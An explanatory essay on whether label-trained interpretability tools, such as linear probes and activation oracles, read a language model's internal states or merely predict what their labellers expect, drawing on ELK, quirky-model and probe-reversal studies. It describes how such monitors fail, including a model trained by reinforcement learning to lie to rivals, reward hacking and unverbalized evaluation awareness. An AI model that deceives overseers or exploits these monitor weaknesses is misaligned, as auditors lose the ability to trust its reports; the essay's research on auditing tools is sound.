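# When interpretability tools trained on human-written labels report our expectations instead of the model's internal states

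## Which interpretability tools learn from labels, and who writes the labels?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and then predicts the next word. Nobody chooses the numbers in between, and people learn very little by looking at them. Researchers therefore build tools that translate these numbers into something readable, such as a category or a sentence.

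Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most tools for detecting or controlling what a model does need either a dictionary of features or labelled examples. With labelled examples, a researcher pairs an internal state of the model with a label, the answer the tool should give about that state, and adjusts the tool until its answers match the labels. The labeller, who may be a person or another language model, can't tell what an internal state means by looking at it, which is why the tool is needed. So the labeller writes down something they do know, usually a fact about the text the model was processing.

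Laboratories now use trained tools in their pre-release audits of models. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's internal states) when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar search with a natural language autoencoder, a relative of the oracle. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in its written output. Auditors therefore have fewer other ways to catch a tool's mistake.

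### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy." becomes roughly eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so eight tokens produce 288 activations, or more than a million numbers.

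Each layer adds its result to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Most of these tools take their activations from it. Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Paris" can reflect the words "The city of Paris" but not "Italy", which comes later. The activation at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence.

We don't know what that last activation contains in any given model. It might hold the topic and the grammar, and perhaps some trace of the fact that the statement is false. Such a property is rarely stored in just one of the 4,096 numbers. Where it exists, it often lies along a direction, meaning that a weighted sum of many of the numbers is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

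### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. Write $h$ for the activation, $w$ for a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ for a constant. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the property holds. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum for the Paris sentence comes to −2, a probe for truth gives the statement a probability of about 0.12 of being true.

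Training means finding good values for $w$ and $b$. The researcher collects a few thousand statements, runs the target model (the model under study) on each, and saves the activation at the full stop from one chosen layer. Each activation $h_i$ then gets a label $y_i$: 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false. An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over the $N$ examples:

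$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

For the Paris sentence $y = 0$, so only the second term counts. A probability of 0.12 gives a loss of about 0.13, while a confident mistake of 0.88 gives a loss of about 2.1. The target model does not change during this process.

The label 0 means that the statement about geography is false. The probe is supposed to reveal whether the target model represents the statement as false at that token and in that layer, but the formula has no separate term for this. If the statement had been about a village the model knows nothing about, the label would still have been 0 and the optimiser would have pushed the probe's output towards 0 just as strongly.

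Geographic labels are at least correct about the world, but labelling other properties takes judgement. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, which is when an AI agent gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. To train such a probe, somebody has to decide which parts of an agent's work count as cheating.

A probe is also limited to the property it was trained to detect. A researcher who wants to measure sentiment as well as truth needs new labels and a new training run. Anthropic gives this limitation, in its account of activation oracles, as one reason for wanting a tool that can act as a probe "on demand" once the researcher writes down the property of interest.

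### Verbalizers and the LatentQA task

A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them in words. The earliest ones needed no labels. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, put an activation into an unmodified copy of the target model and let the copy generate text. This works only some of the time, because an activation from the middle of a network looks quite different from the inputs that the network's first layers normally handle.

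Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed training the copy instead. In their task, LatentQA, a system receives one or more activations and any question about them in ordinary language, and has to answer in ordinary language. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, starts from a copy of the target model, called the decoder. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they took activations from layer 15 of the target and inserted them at layer 0 of the decoder, followed by the question. They trained the decoder to give a higher probability to the labelled answer. The loss is again cross-entropy, now over the words of an answer rather than a single yes or no.

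The trained decoder beat Patchscopes by an average of 38.2 percentage points and linear probes by 32.2 on six tests of factual recall, such as naming a country's currency from the activations of the country's name. The probes still did better at naming an athlete's position. The gain over Patchscopes, which uses an untrained copy of the model, shows why researchers make labels despite the effort.

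OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model, wrote the labels for Pan and colleagues. They needed conversations in which an assistant has a tendency that can be described in words, so they placed an instruction (the "control") before an ordinary user message (the "stimulus"). In their simplest example, the control is to imagine being a pirate, the stimulus is a question about the colour of the sky, and the reply is "It be blue, matey". A suitable question about this dialogue is "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer is "Like a pirate". The model wrote the controls in bulk, expanded each into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 8,703 about information supplied in the conversation, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

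o1, not the target model, wrote the assistant's replies in these dialogues. Pan and colleagues had noticed that a target model does not always follow the control, so they chose a more capable model that does. This makes the dialogues cleaner, but it also moves the labels further from the target model's internal states, which they are meant to describe. The target model processes a conversation in which another model played the pirate. The label is based on the instruction, so it stays the same even if the target model would have answered in plain English.

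Some labels describe how the model would behave in a conversation that never took place. One control calls for a reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris" to a user's message about setting ambitious goals. A training question then asks how the model will talk about past difficulties, which never come up, and the labelled answer is that it should recount them with an air of superiority. This answer is o1's inference. It may well be sensible, but no part of the procedure compared it with the target model's behaviour.

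Pan and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. A decoder given activations from the control can answer by recovering the instruction's words, so in part of the data they gave it only activations from the user's message, or from the message and reply. These activations still carry some trace of the control because activations at later tokens depend on earlier tokens. They also listed as a limitation the risk of teaching the decoder to hallucinate, since "it is training on activations which lack ground truth labels".

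Most trained verbalizers learn from written labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an exception, the natural language autoencoder, which replaces those labels with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on many kinds of question about activations, in the hope that it can also answer questions unlike those it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The procedure for the open models was as follows.

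A researcher runs the target model on a text, such as the Paris sentence, and saves activations from one layer. In training, that layer is a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. Layer 18 is the halfway point in Qwen3-8B. Suppose the saved activations come from "in", "Italy" and the full stop, and call them $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$.

The oracle, which began as a copy of the target model, now gets a prompt of its own: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this statement true?" The three question marks are placeholders, one for each saved activation. The Paris sentence itself does not appear. The oracle processes the prompt in the usual way through its first two layers, so that each placeholder has an activation $h_i$ of its own. At that point the program adds the saved activation to it:

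$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector. Dividing $v_i$ by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ makes the added vector as long as $h_i$. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, let $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let $v = (0, 20)$. The direction of $v$ is $(0, 1)$, the scaled version is $(0, 5)$, and adding it to $h$ gives $(3, 9)$. If $v$ were $(0, 200)$, the result would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its magnitude. This scaling also gives activations from different layers, and differences between two activations, a comparable strength.

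Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation outright. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that after the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew during training to about 100,000 times their former length, which is why they switched to adding. (The Claude version still replaces, at the first layer.)

The oracle's remaining layers then run as normal and produce an answer, which should be "No" here. During training, the program compares the answer with the label and updates a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network. Switching the adapter off restores the original target model, so the same network can supply the activations and learn to describe them. For Qwen3-8B, the whole process takes about ten hours on a single H100 processor.

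### A million examples

The training set has roughly a million examples of three kinds.

In about 600,000 of the training examples, the oracle receives one activation or a run of neighbouring ones and must predict the tokens just before or just after them. The main text of *Activation Oracles* gives a maximum of 20 tokens, while its appendix gives 50. Half of the source text comes from web pages and half from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Nobody has to annotate these examples, because the correct answers are already in the text.

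Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing datasets. They cover true and false statements, relations (such as which sport a person plays), the sentiment of film reviews, the gender of the person a text is about, whether one sentence follows from another, the names a text mentions, and the tense of a verb. Two datasets, the true and false statements and the sentence pairs, already contain both right and wrong cases. The other five give only the correct category for each item, so Karvonen and colleagues put a wrong category into the question for a random half of the items and set the answer to "No". For example, they pair a text about London with a question about another city. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around twenty phrasings of each question.

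The last 64,000 are questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. These questions, along with o1's answers, come directly from Pan and colleagues' dataset.

Karvonen and colleagues compared training sets of 400,000 examples. The oracle did better on most of their tests when 60% of the examples involved predicting nearby text, which requires no labeller, than when all of them were yes/no and system-prompt questions. It also matched or beat earlier methods for reading activations at finding behaviour deliberately planted in models.

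### Where the labels come from

| Tool or training data | Source of the label | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A person's or language model's judgement of the text, or a known fact | The activation contains the property, in a form that a weighted sum can find |
| LatentQA decoder, and the oracle's system-prompt questions | Text that o1 wrote with the instruction in view | The target model has taken up the instruction in the way o1 describes |
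| Oracle's yes/no questions | The category in an existing dataset, or a wrong category that gives the answer "No" | The target model has worked out the property by the chosen token and layer |
| Oracle's prediction of nearby text | The text itself | The activation carries enough information about the words around it |

In every row, the label describes the input, or what somebody inferred from the input, and the researchers assume that the label also applies to the activation. That assumption is safer for some labels than for others. A model that predicts text well has to keep track of the language and tense of its input, so a label about tense is probably safe. A label about the truth of an obscure claim is less safe. The sentiment labels in the film-review set are crowd workers' opinions of short phrases, and a model could reasonably represent "contains no wit, only labored gags" in terms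 that do not match a crowd worker's "negative".

Some labels may describe facts that the activation cannot contain. For two thirds of the yes/no examples, the oracle gets a single activation from a random position one to five tokens before the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues randomized the position because an oracle trained on one fixed position did badly at others. In a sentence as short as the one about Paris, the activation may come from "is" or "in". It then cannot contain the fact that the statement is false, because the model has not yet processed "Italy", but the label is still "No". This may affect only a small part of the data, since most texts are longer and most properties show up earlier, but the procedure has no step that would detect it.

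The rule for assigning labels is also the same at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, regardless of what the target model has computed by then. In later tests, Karvonen and colleagues found much worse results on activations from the earliest layers. They suggest that these layers contain less of the relevant information, and also that the oracle had never trained on layers that early. The scores alone do not distinguish between the two explanations.

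Examples without a labeller also have this problem. If the oracle receives the activation at "in" and has to predict the next word, the correct answer is "Italy", because that is the next word in the sentence. But a target model trained on accurate geography presumably gave "France" a higher probability. The oracle is therefore rewarded for guessing what the author wrote, and a faithful report of the model's own prediction would count as an error. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) makes a similar objection, that predicting what comes next in ordinary training text requires knowledge of the earlier text but not much knowledge of the model's internal states.

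*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to fix this by replacing the web pages with text that the target model wrote, so that the words that follow are at least the model's own. The average score on the paper's tests rose from 0.244 to 0.274, which it calls a minor uplift.

Newer recipes have moved some way in that direction. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B. A fifth of the training is predicting responses, and another 5% is predicting the next step of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The other three quarters is still describing users and predicting web text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) reuses the older mix, again with about a million examples, for an oracle on the same Qwen model.

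The original recipe also has no examples where the correct answer is that the activation lacks the information. Every question about the Paris sentence has a definite answer, so the oracle learns to give one. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

Researchers ask these oracles questions that probably no labeller could have answered. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an oracle trained with the original recipe receives an activation and the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" None of the three kinds of training data was designed to label that belief.

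## Why would a tool learn to predict the labeller instead of reading the model?

When asked the question about evaluation, an oracle may just give the answer a labeller would have guessed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this worry before activation oracles existed, using a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. Eliciting latent knowledge, usually shortened to ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report things it has worked out that people cannot check for themselves.

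### The vault and the reporter

An AI system guards the diamond by operating locks, sensors and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. To choose a plan, it uses a predictor, a network that takes footage from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show afterwards. A person watches the predicted footage and decides whether the outcome looks good.

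A plan can look good because the diamond is safe or because a thief has replaced it with a convincing fake, and the footage is the same either way. But the predictor had to work out what the actions would lead to, so its internal state probably reflects the swap even though its output does not.

The owner therefore adds a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, and trains it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter does the same job as a probe or an activation oracle. In the training cases, a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so a person who watches the footage can label every case correctly. The owner hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI tampers in ways nobody would notice.

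Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that represents where the diamond is and puts it into words. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude, and answers with that. The two always agree on the easy cases. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because a person watching would think so.

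With a language model, the input text takes the place of the footage. A tool acts like the human simulator if it recovers enough of the text from the activation to guess what the labeller would write about that text. This is often possible because activations carry a lot of information about the text.

### Why the training loss cannot separate them

Write $t(h)$ for the answer that the direct translator gives to an activation $h$, and $s(h)$ for the answer of the simulator. The training loss of any tool $f$ is an average of penalties $\ell$, each of which depends only on the tool's answer and the label:

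$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(h_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If $t(h_i) = s(h_i)$ for every labelled case, then $L(t) = L(s)$ for any penalty and any $N$, so adding more cases of the same kind does not help distinguish the two functions. Testing on held-out cases, the usual safeguard, does not help either if the functions also agree on those cases.

Labels can make the problem worse when they disagree with the model's internal state. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 conversations, half of which begin with an instruction to talk like a pirate. The tool must answer the question "Will the assistant speak like a pirate?", and the labeller writes "Yes" whenever the instruction is there. But in 50 of the 500 conversations with the instruction, the target model has disregarded it, and its internal state is that of a model about to answer in plain English.

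A tool that reports the state gives the labelled answer in 950 conversations and scores 95%. A tool that looks for traces of the instruction and answers accordingly scores 100%. The gap is larger in cross-entropy loss. If both tools put 99% probability on their own answers, the one that predicts the labeller has an average loss of about 0.01 and the one that reports the state has 0.24, nearly all of it from the 50 conversations where its answer differs from the label. Lowering its confidence to 95% throughout only reduces its loss to about 0.20. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the tool away from reporting the state, because of the cases in which the report would have told the researcher something new.

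Now suppose the researcher finds the 50 conversations and deletes them. Both tools score 100% on the remaining 950, so the loss no longer favours either. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

Finding the 50 is itself difficult. The researcher could let the target model reply and see whether it talks like a pirate, but many properties researchers care about don't show in a reply. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that any experiment that labels an account of an activation as true or false "either solves the ELK problem or assumes it away". A researcher can check a claim about the conversation against the transcript, but has no comparable record for checking a claim about the hidden state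 or what the model plans.

The example also assumes that the 50 labels follow a rule the tool can learn. If the labeller had made 50 random slips instead, a tool could predict them only by memorising them. Research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones supports this distinction. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), theory in that field suggests that the strong model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also says that models have an incentive to fit systematic errors. The pirate labels are systematically wrong because they always follow the instruction.

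Christiano and colleagues explain why better labels might not solve the problem. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it, and label the result from their knowledge of what they did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks for every trick a human might think of, would fit all the new labels and still fail on a trick that only the AI understands.

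### Plausible and faithful explanations

A tool that predicts the labeller will tend to convince people who think as the labeller does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Their sense of "faithful" is slightly narrower than the one needed for activations, because an activation may contain information that the model never uses in a prediction.

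Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations that people have written. They conclude that plausibility dominates in such a system and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. The system-prompt questions in an activation oracle's training are similar, except that a language model writes the answers instead of a person. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

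They therefore advise against using human judgement to evaluate whether an explanation is faithful, since people cannot tell: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also advise against using human-provided gold labels (the answers a dataset treats as correct), because these bring in people's assumptions about what the model should do. An explanation has to work for a model's mistakes too. In the pirate example, judges who read the 50 disputed conversations would probably side with the tool that repeats the instruction.

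An explanation can help its users without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions because the highlights look more sensible when the model is correct, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

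Taken strictly, this advice would rule out most of the tests researchers can run on a verbalizer, because somebody has to compare its claims with something. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method can be faithful enough for one task or kind of input and not for another. Training on human labels also doesn't by itself make a tool unfaithful. In 950 of the 1,000 pirate conversations, the labeller's answer correctly described the model's state.

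### When reading the state is the easier solution

Inductive bias probably often favours reading the model's state. If a property lies along a direction in the activation, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B can read it with 4,096 weights and one constant. Those are far too few parameters to reconstruct a sentence and then reason about how a crowd worker would judge it.

Christiano and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while the direct translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each concept. The translator can also reuse the predictor's computation instead of drawing conclusions from scratch, as the simulator must. Penalising complexity or computing time during training might therefore favour the translator.

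They then give a counterexample to each penalty. The penalty on complexity fails if a very large predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics, because finding "the diamond" in it might then take a more complicated function than imitating a person would. Imitating a person doesn't get more complicated as the predictor grows. The penalty on computing time fails if people's conclusions in the training cases are easy to compute. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar counterexample to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter could satisfy it by using the state as a random seed to pick one of several stories that fit the footage.

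These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it does.

In some experiments, a model trained on a weaker model's labels does more than imitate them, which gives grounds for optimism. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the finding that a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovers a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One proposed explanation is that training stops before the stronger model has fully learned the weaker one's errors. The finding concerns how well a model does a task, so it bears only indirectly on what a tool reads from another model's activations.

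The comparison of how hard the two strategies are also assumes that the tool has to build its simulation of the labeller from scratch, which may be wrong. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could read both what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. If a target model represents what other people think, it may also have a direction in its activations that can stand in for the labeller's opinion, and a probe could read that as easily as the model's own view.

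A verbalizer is more prone than a probe to predicting the labeller. It starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned to predict what people write, so it probably needs very little further training to imitate a labeller. The argument from simplicity is strongest for small probes, and researchers have also tested it most directly on them.

### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an experimental version of the vault problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 78. In the product-review dataset, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from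 a list of 2,000 positive words. They used 12 such datasets and eight base models, ranging from Pythia 410M to Pythia 12B and including Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, to make 96 quirky models.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on prompts that contain Alice's name, with her correct answers as the labels. They pointed out that such a probe could detect either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. They then applied the probe to Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

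This is the situation after the researcher deletes the 50 conversations. The labels are all correct, both solutions fit them, and the test shows which one training produces. But the rival solution is the model's own output, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a tool that imitates a labeller with mistaken opinions.

They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. They also needed a scale that takes into account how well a probe could possibly do:

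$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's prompts with his wrong answers scores against the truth. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct answers.

The best method, logistic regression on pairs of activations (one for each possible answer to the question), recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder version, Mallen and colleagues trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. So the probes generally reported the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one, on questions harder than any in their training.

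Probes in the middle layers usually predicted the truth, but some in later layers predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on its own kind of data as it does at any layer. The wording of the prompts also mattered. On the harder test with Mistral 7B, replacing one fixed template with a mixture of templates lowered recovery only from 87% to 83% for logistic regression on pairs, but from 87% to 71% for a simpler probe built from the difference between average activations on the same pairs.

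The floor also shows that systematic labelling errors can lead a probe to learn the labeller's rule even when the activations encode the truth linearly. At the final layer, a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered the truth with an AUROC of about 0.86. A probe trained on the same kind of activations with Bob's labels scored 0.53, because it learned the rule those labels followed.

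### Later tests, from 2025 and 2026

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual internal activity, and it separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal case in the quirky datasets had the name Alice and every odd one had the name Bob, so a detector could do well by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) identified this weakness in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names instead, and tested the detectors on names absent from their training. Detection on Mistral 7B was then worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. None of their detectors worked across all models and tasks.

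This is a bigger problem for the anomaly detector than for the probes. In the probes' training data, Alice's name appears with both true and false statements, so it doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. A probe is trained to detect the true bit in conversations with allies, where the true bit is always also the answer the game calls for. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that scores $a$ at detecting the true bit must score $1 - a$ at detecting the answer the game calls for.

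Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, an almost perfect reversal of the truth. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

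In another of Jayabahu's tests, on Llama-3.1-8B, validation did not distinguish between two probes that performed very differently elsewhere. Both scored 100% on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the probe that came from the prompt wording under test had an AUROC of 0.080, while the one from a reference wording had an AUROC of 0.986.

Jayabahu's probes read the true bit at earlier layers and reversed it only at later ones, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues had seen. Probing too early also causes errors. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but classified negated statements almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing the probes only on the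 kind of statements they were trained on would not have revealed which layers to avoid.

A further limit of Jayabahu's positive result is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe might read a leftover copy of the input. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. That delay is evidence against simple copying, although the model in this version lied to rivals only part of the time.

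In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on two sets of cases where the truth differs from what a user expects. In one, they told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. In the other, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these two sets, barely better than guessing, so they tracked neither the truth nor the expectation reliably. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so a general truth direction existed that the narrower training data had failed to pick out.

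Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried to remove the ambiguity in advance. They found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B that reversed after a user announced that it was opposite day. They suspected the direction tracked the answer the situation called for, so they refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data. The new direction still worked for general science questions. But in a role-play about chakras and a conversation about whether the model is conscious, it reversed for questions on those topics.

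It is hard to tell whether the second direction failed, because the model's own representation of those topics may have changed during the conversation. If it did, the probe was accurate and the fixed label was out of date. Lampinen and colleagues also had to decide which answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) to label as factual, and they chose the denial. They added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

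In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four language models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Lu used answer keys to label the answers and computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect ones. The training data included answers that the model had misjudged. Lu then applied the direction from one subject to misjudged answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, it ranked wrong answers that the model believed above right answers that it rejected, which matched the model's judgements rather than the answer keys.

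The direction followed the model's judgement even where the labels contradicted it, which is encouraging for someone who wants to know what the model represents, though a failure for someone who wants a detector of correct answers. Lu tested models with no more than 14 billion parameters and kept only the cases in which they were confident. A difference between two averages also has very little capacity to fit exceptions, whereas a verbalizer with billions of weights could learn each of the labeller's 50 disagreements individually.

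## How does the expected answer leak into an explanation?

A tool can imitate its labeller only if it has some clue about what the labeller would say. *Label leakage* happens when information about the expected answer reaches an explanation by a route other than the internal state that the explanation should describe. For example, an activation oracle might recover the words of an instruction from an activation and base its answer on those words. An auditor can also leak the answer by asking a question that hints at it.

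Researchers have measured leakage in older systems that explain their own decisions, either in sentences or in scores for concepts that people chose. Leakage is easier to detect in these systems because a researcher can remove the input or the explanation and see how well an observer can still guess the decision.

### Explanations by people who knew the answer

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise is that an adult in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and a worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

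The workers saw the label before they wrote, and their wording often reflects it. For neutral pairs, some wrote that "just because" the premise is true doesn't mean the hypothesis is. For entailments, some wrote that one sentence "implies" the other. Camburu and colleagues replaced the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total. Even so, a classifier given only the explanation picked the right label 96.83% of the time.

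They then trained a network to predict the label and write an explanation for it. During training, they put the correct label before each human explanation, and in use they replaced it with the network's own prediction. The part that writes explanations could therefore learn what people say about contradictions without learning anything about why the network had chosen "contradiction".

The network's explanations scored well on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. They scored 22.40, while one worker's explanations scored 22.51 against those of two other workers. But when Camburu and colleagues read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they judged only 34.68% correct among the 80 pairs where the network had predicted the right label, and they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. Their own check was also a test of plausibility,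 because they counted an explanation as correct if it made a sound argument about the two sentences, whether or not the network had used that argument.

In another design, one network wrote the explanation first and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64.27% in the better version, while label accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.71%. Although the label depends on the explanation in this design, the first network could still select a label and pass it to the second through a phrase such as "just because".

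### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. An explanation that just repeats the output would do very well on this test. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a correction, usually called LAS.

Their observer, the simulator, is another language model. It guesses the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it guesses correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Write $x_i$ for an input, $e_i$ for the explanation and $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's output. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid \cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator guesses the output correctly from what stands after the bar, and 0 if it does not. The effect of one explanation is

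$$d_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$$

LAS averages this effect separately over the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking explanations, and then takes the mean of the two averages:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{non-leaking}} d_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{leaking}} d_i\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. For those 90, the simulator is right 63 times from the input alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 30 percentage points. For the other ten, it is right 8 times from the input alone and 5 times with the explanation, a loss of 30 points. Overall, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 71% to 95%, but the LAS is zero because it gives the two groups equal weight, so the gain and the loss cancel.

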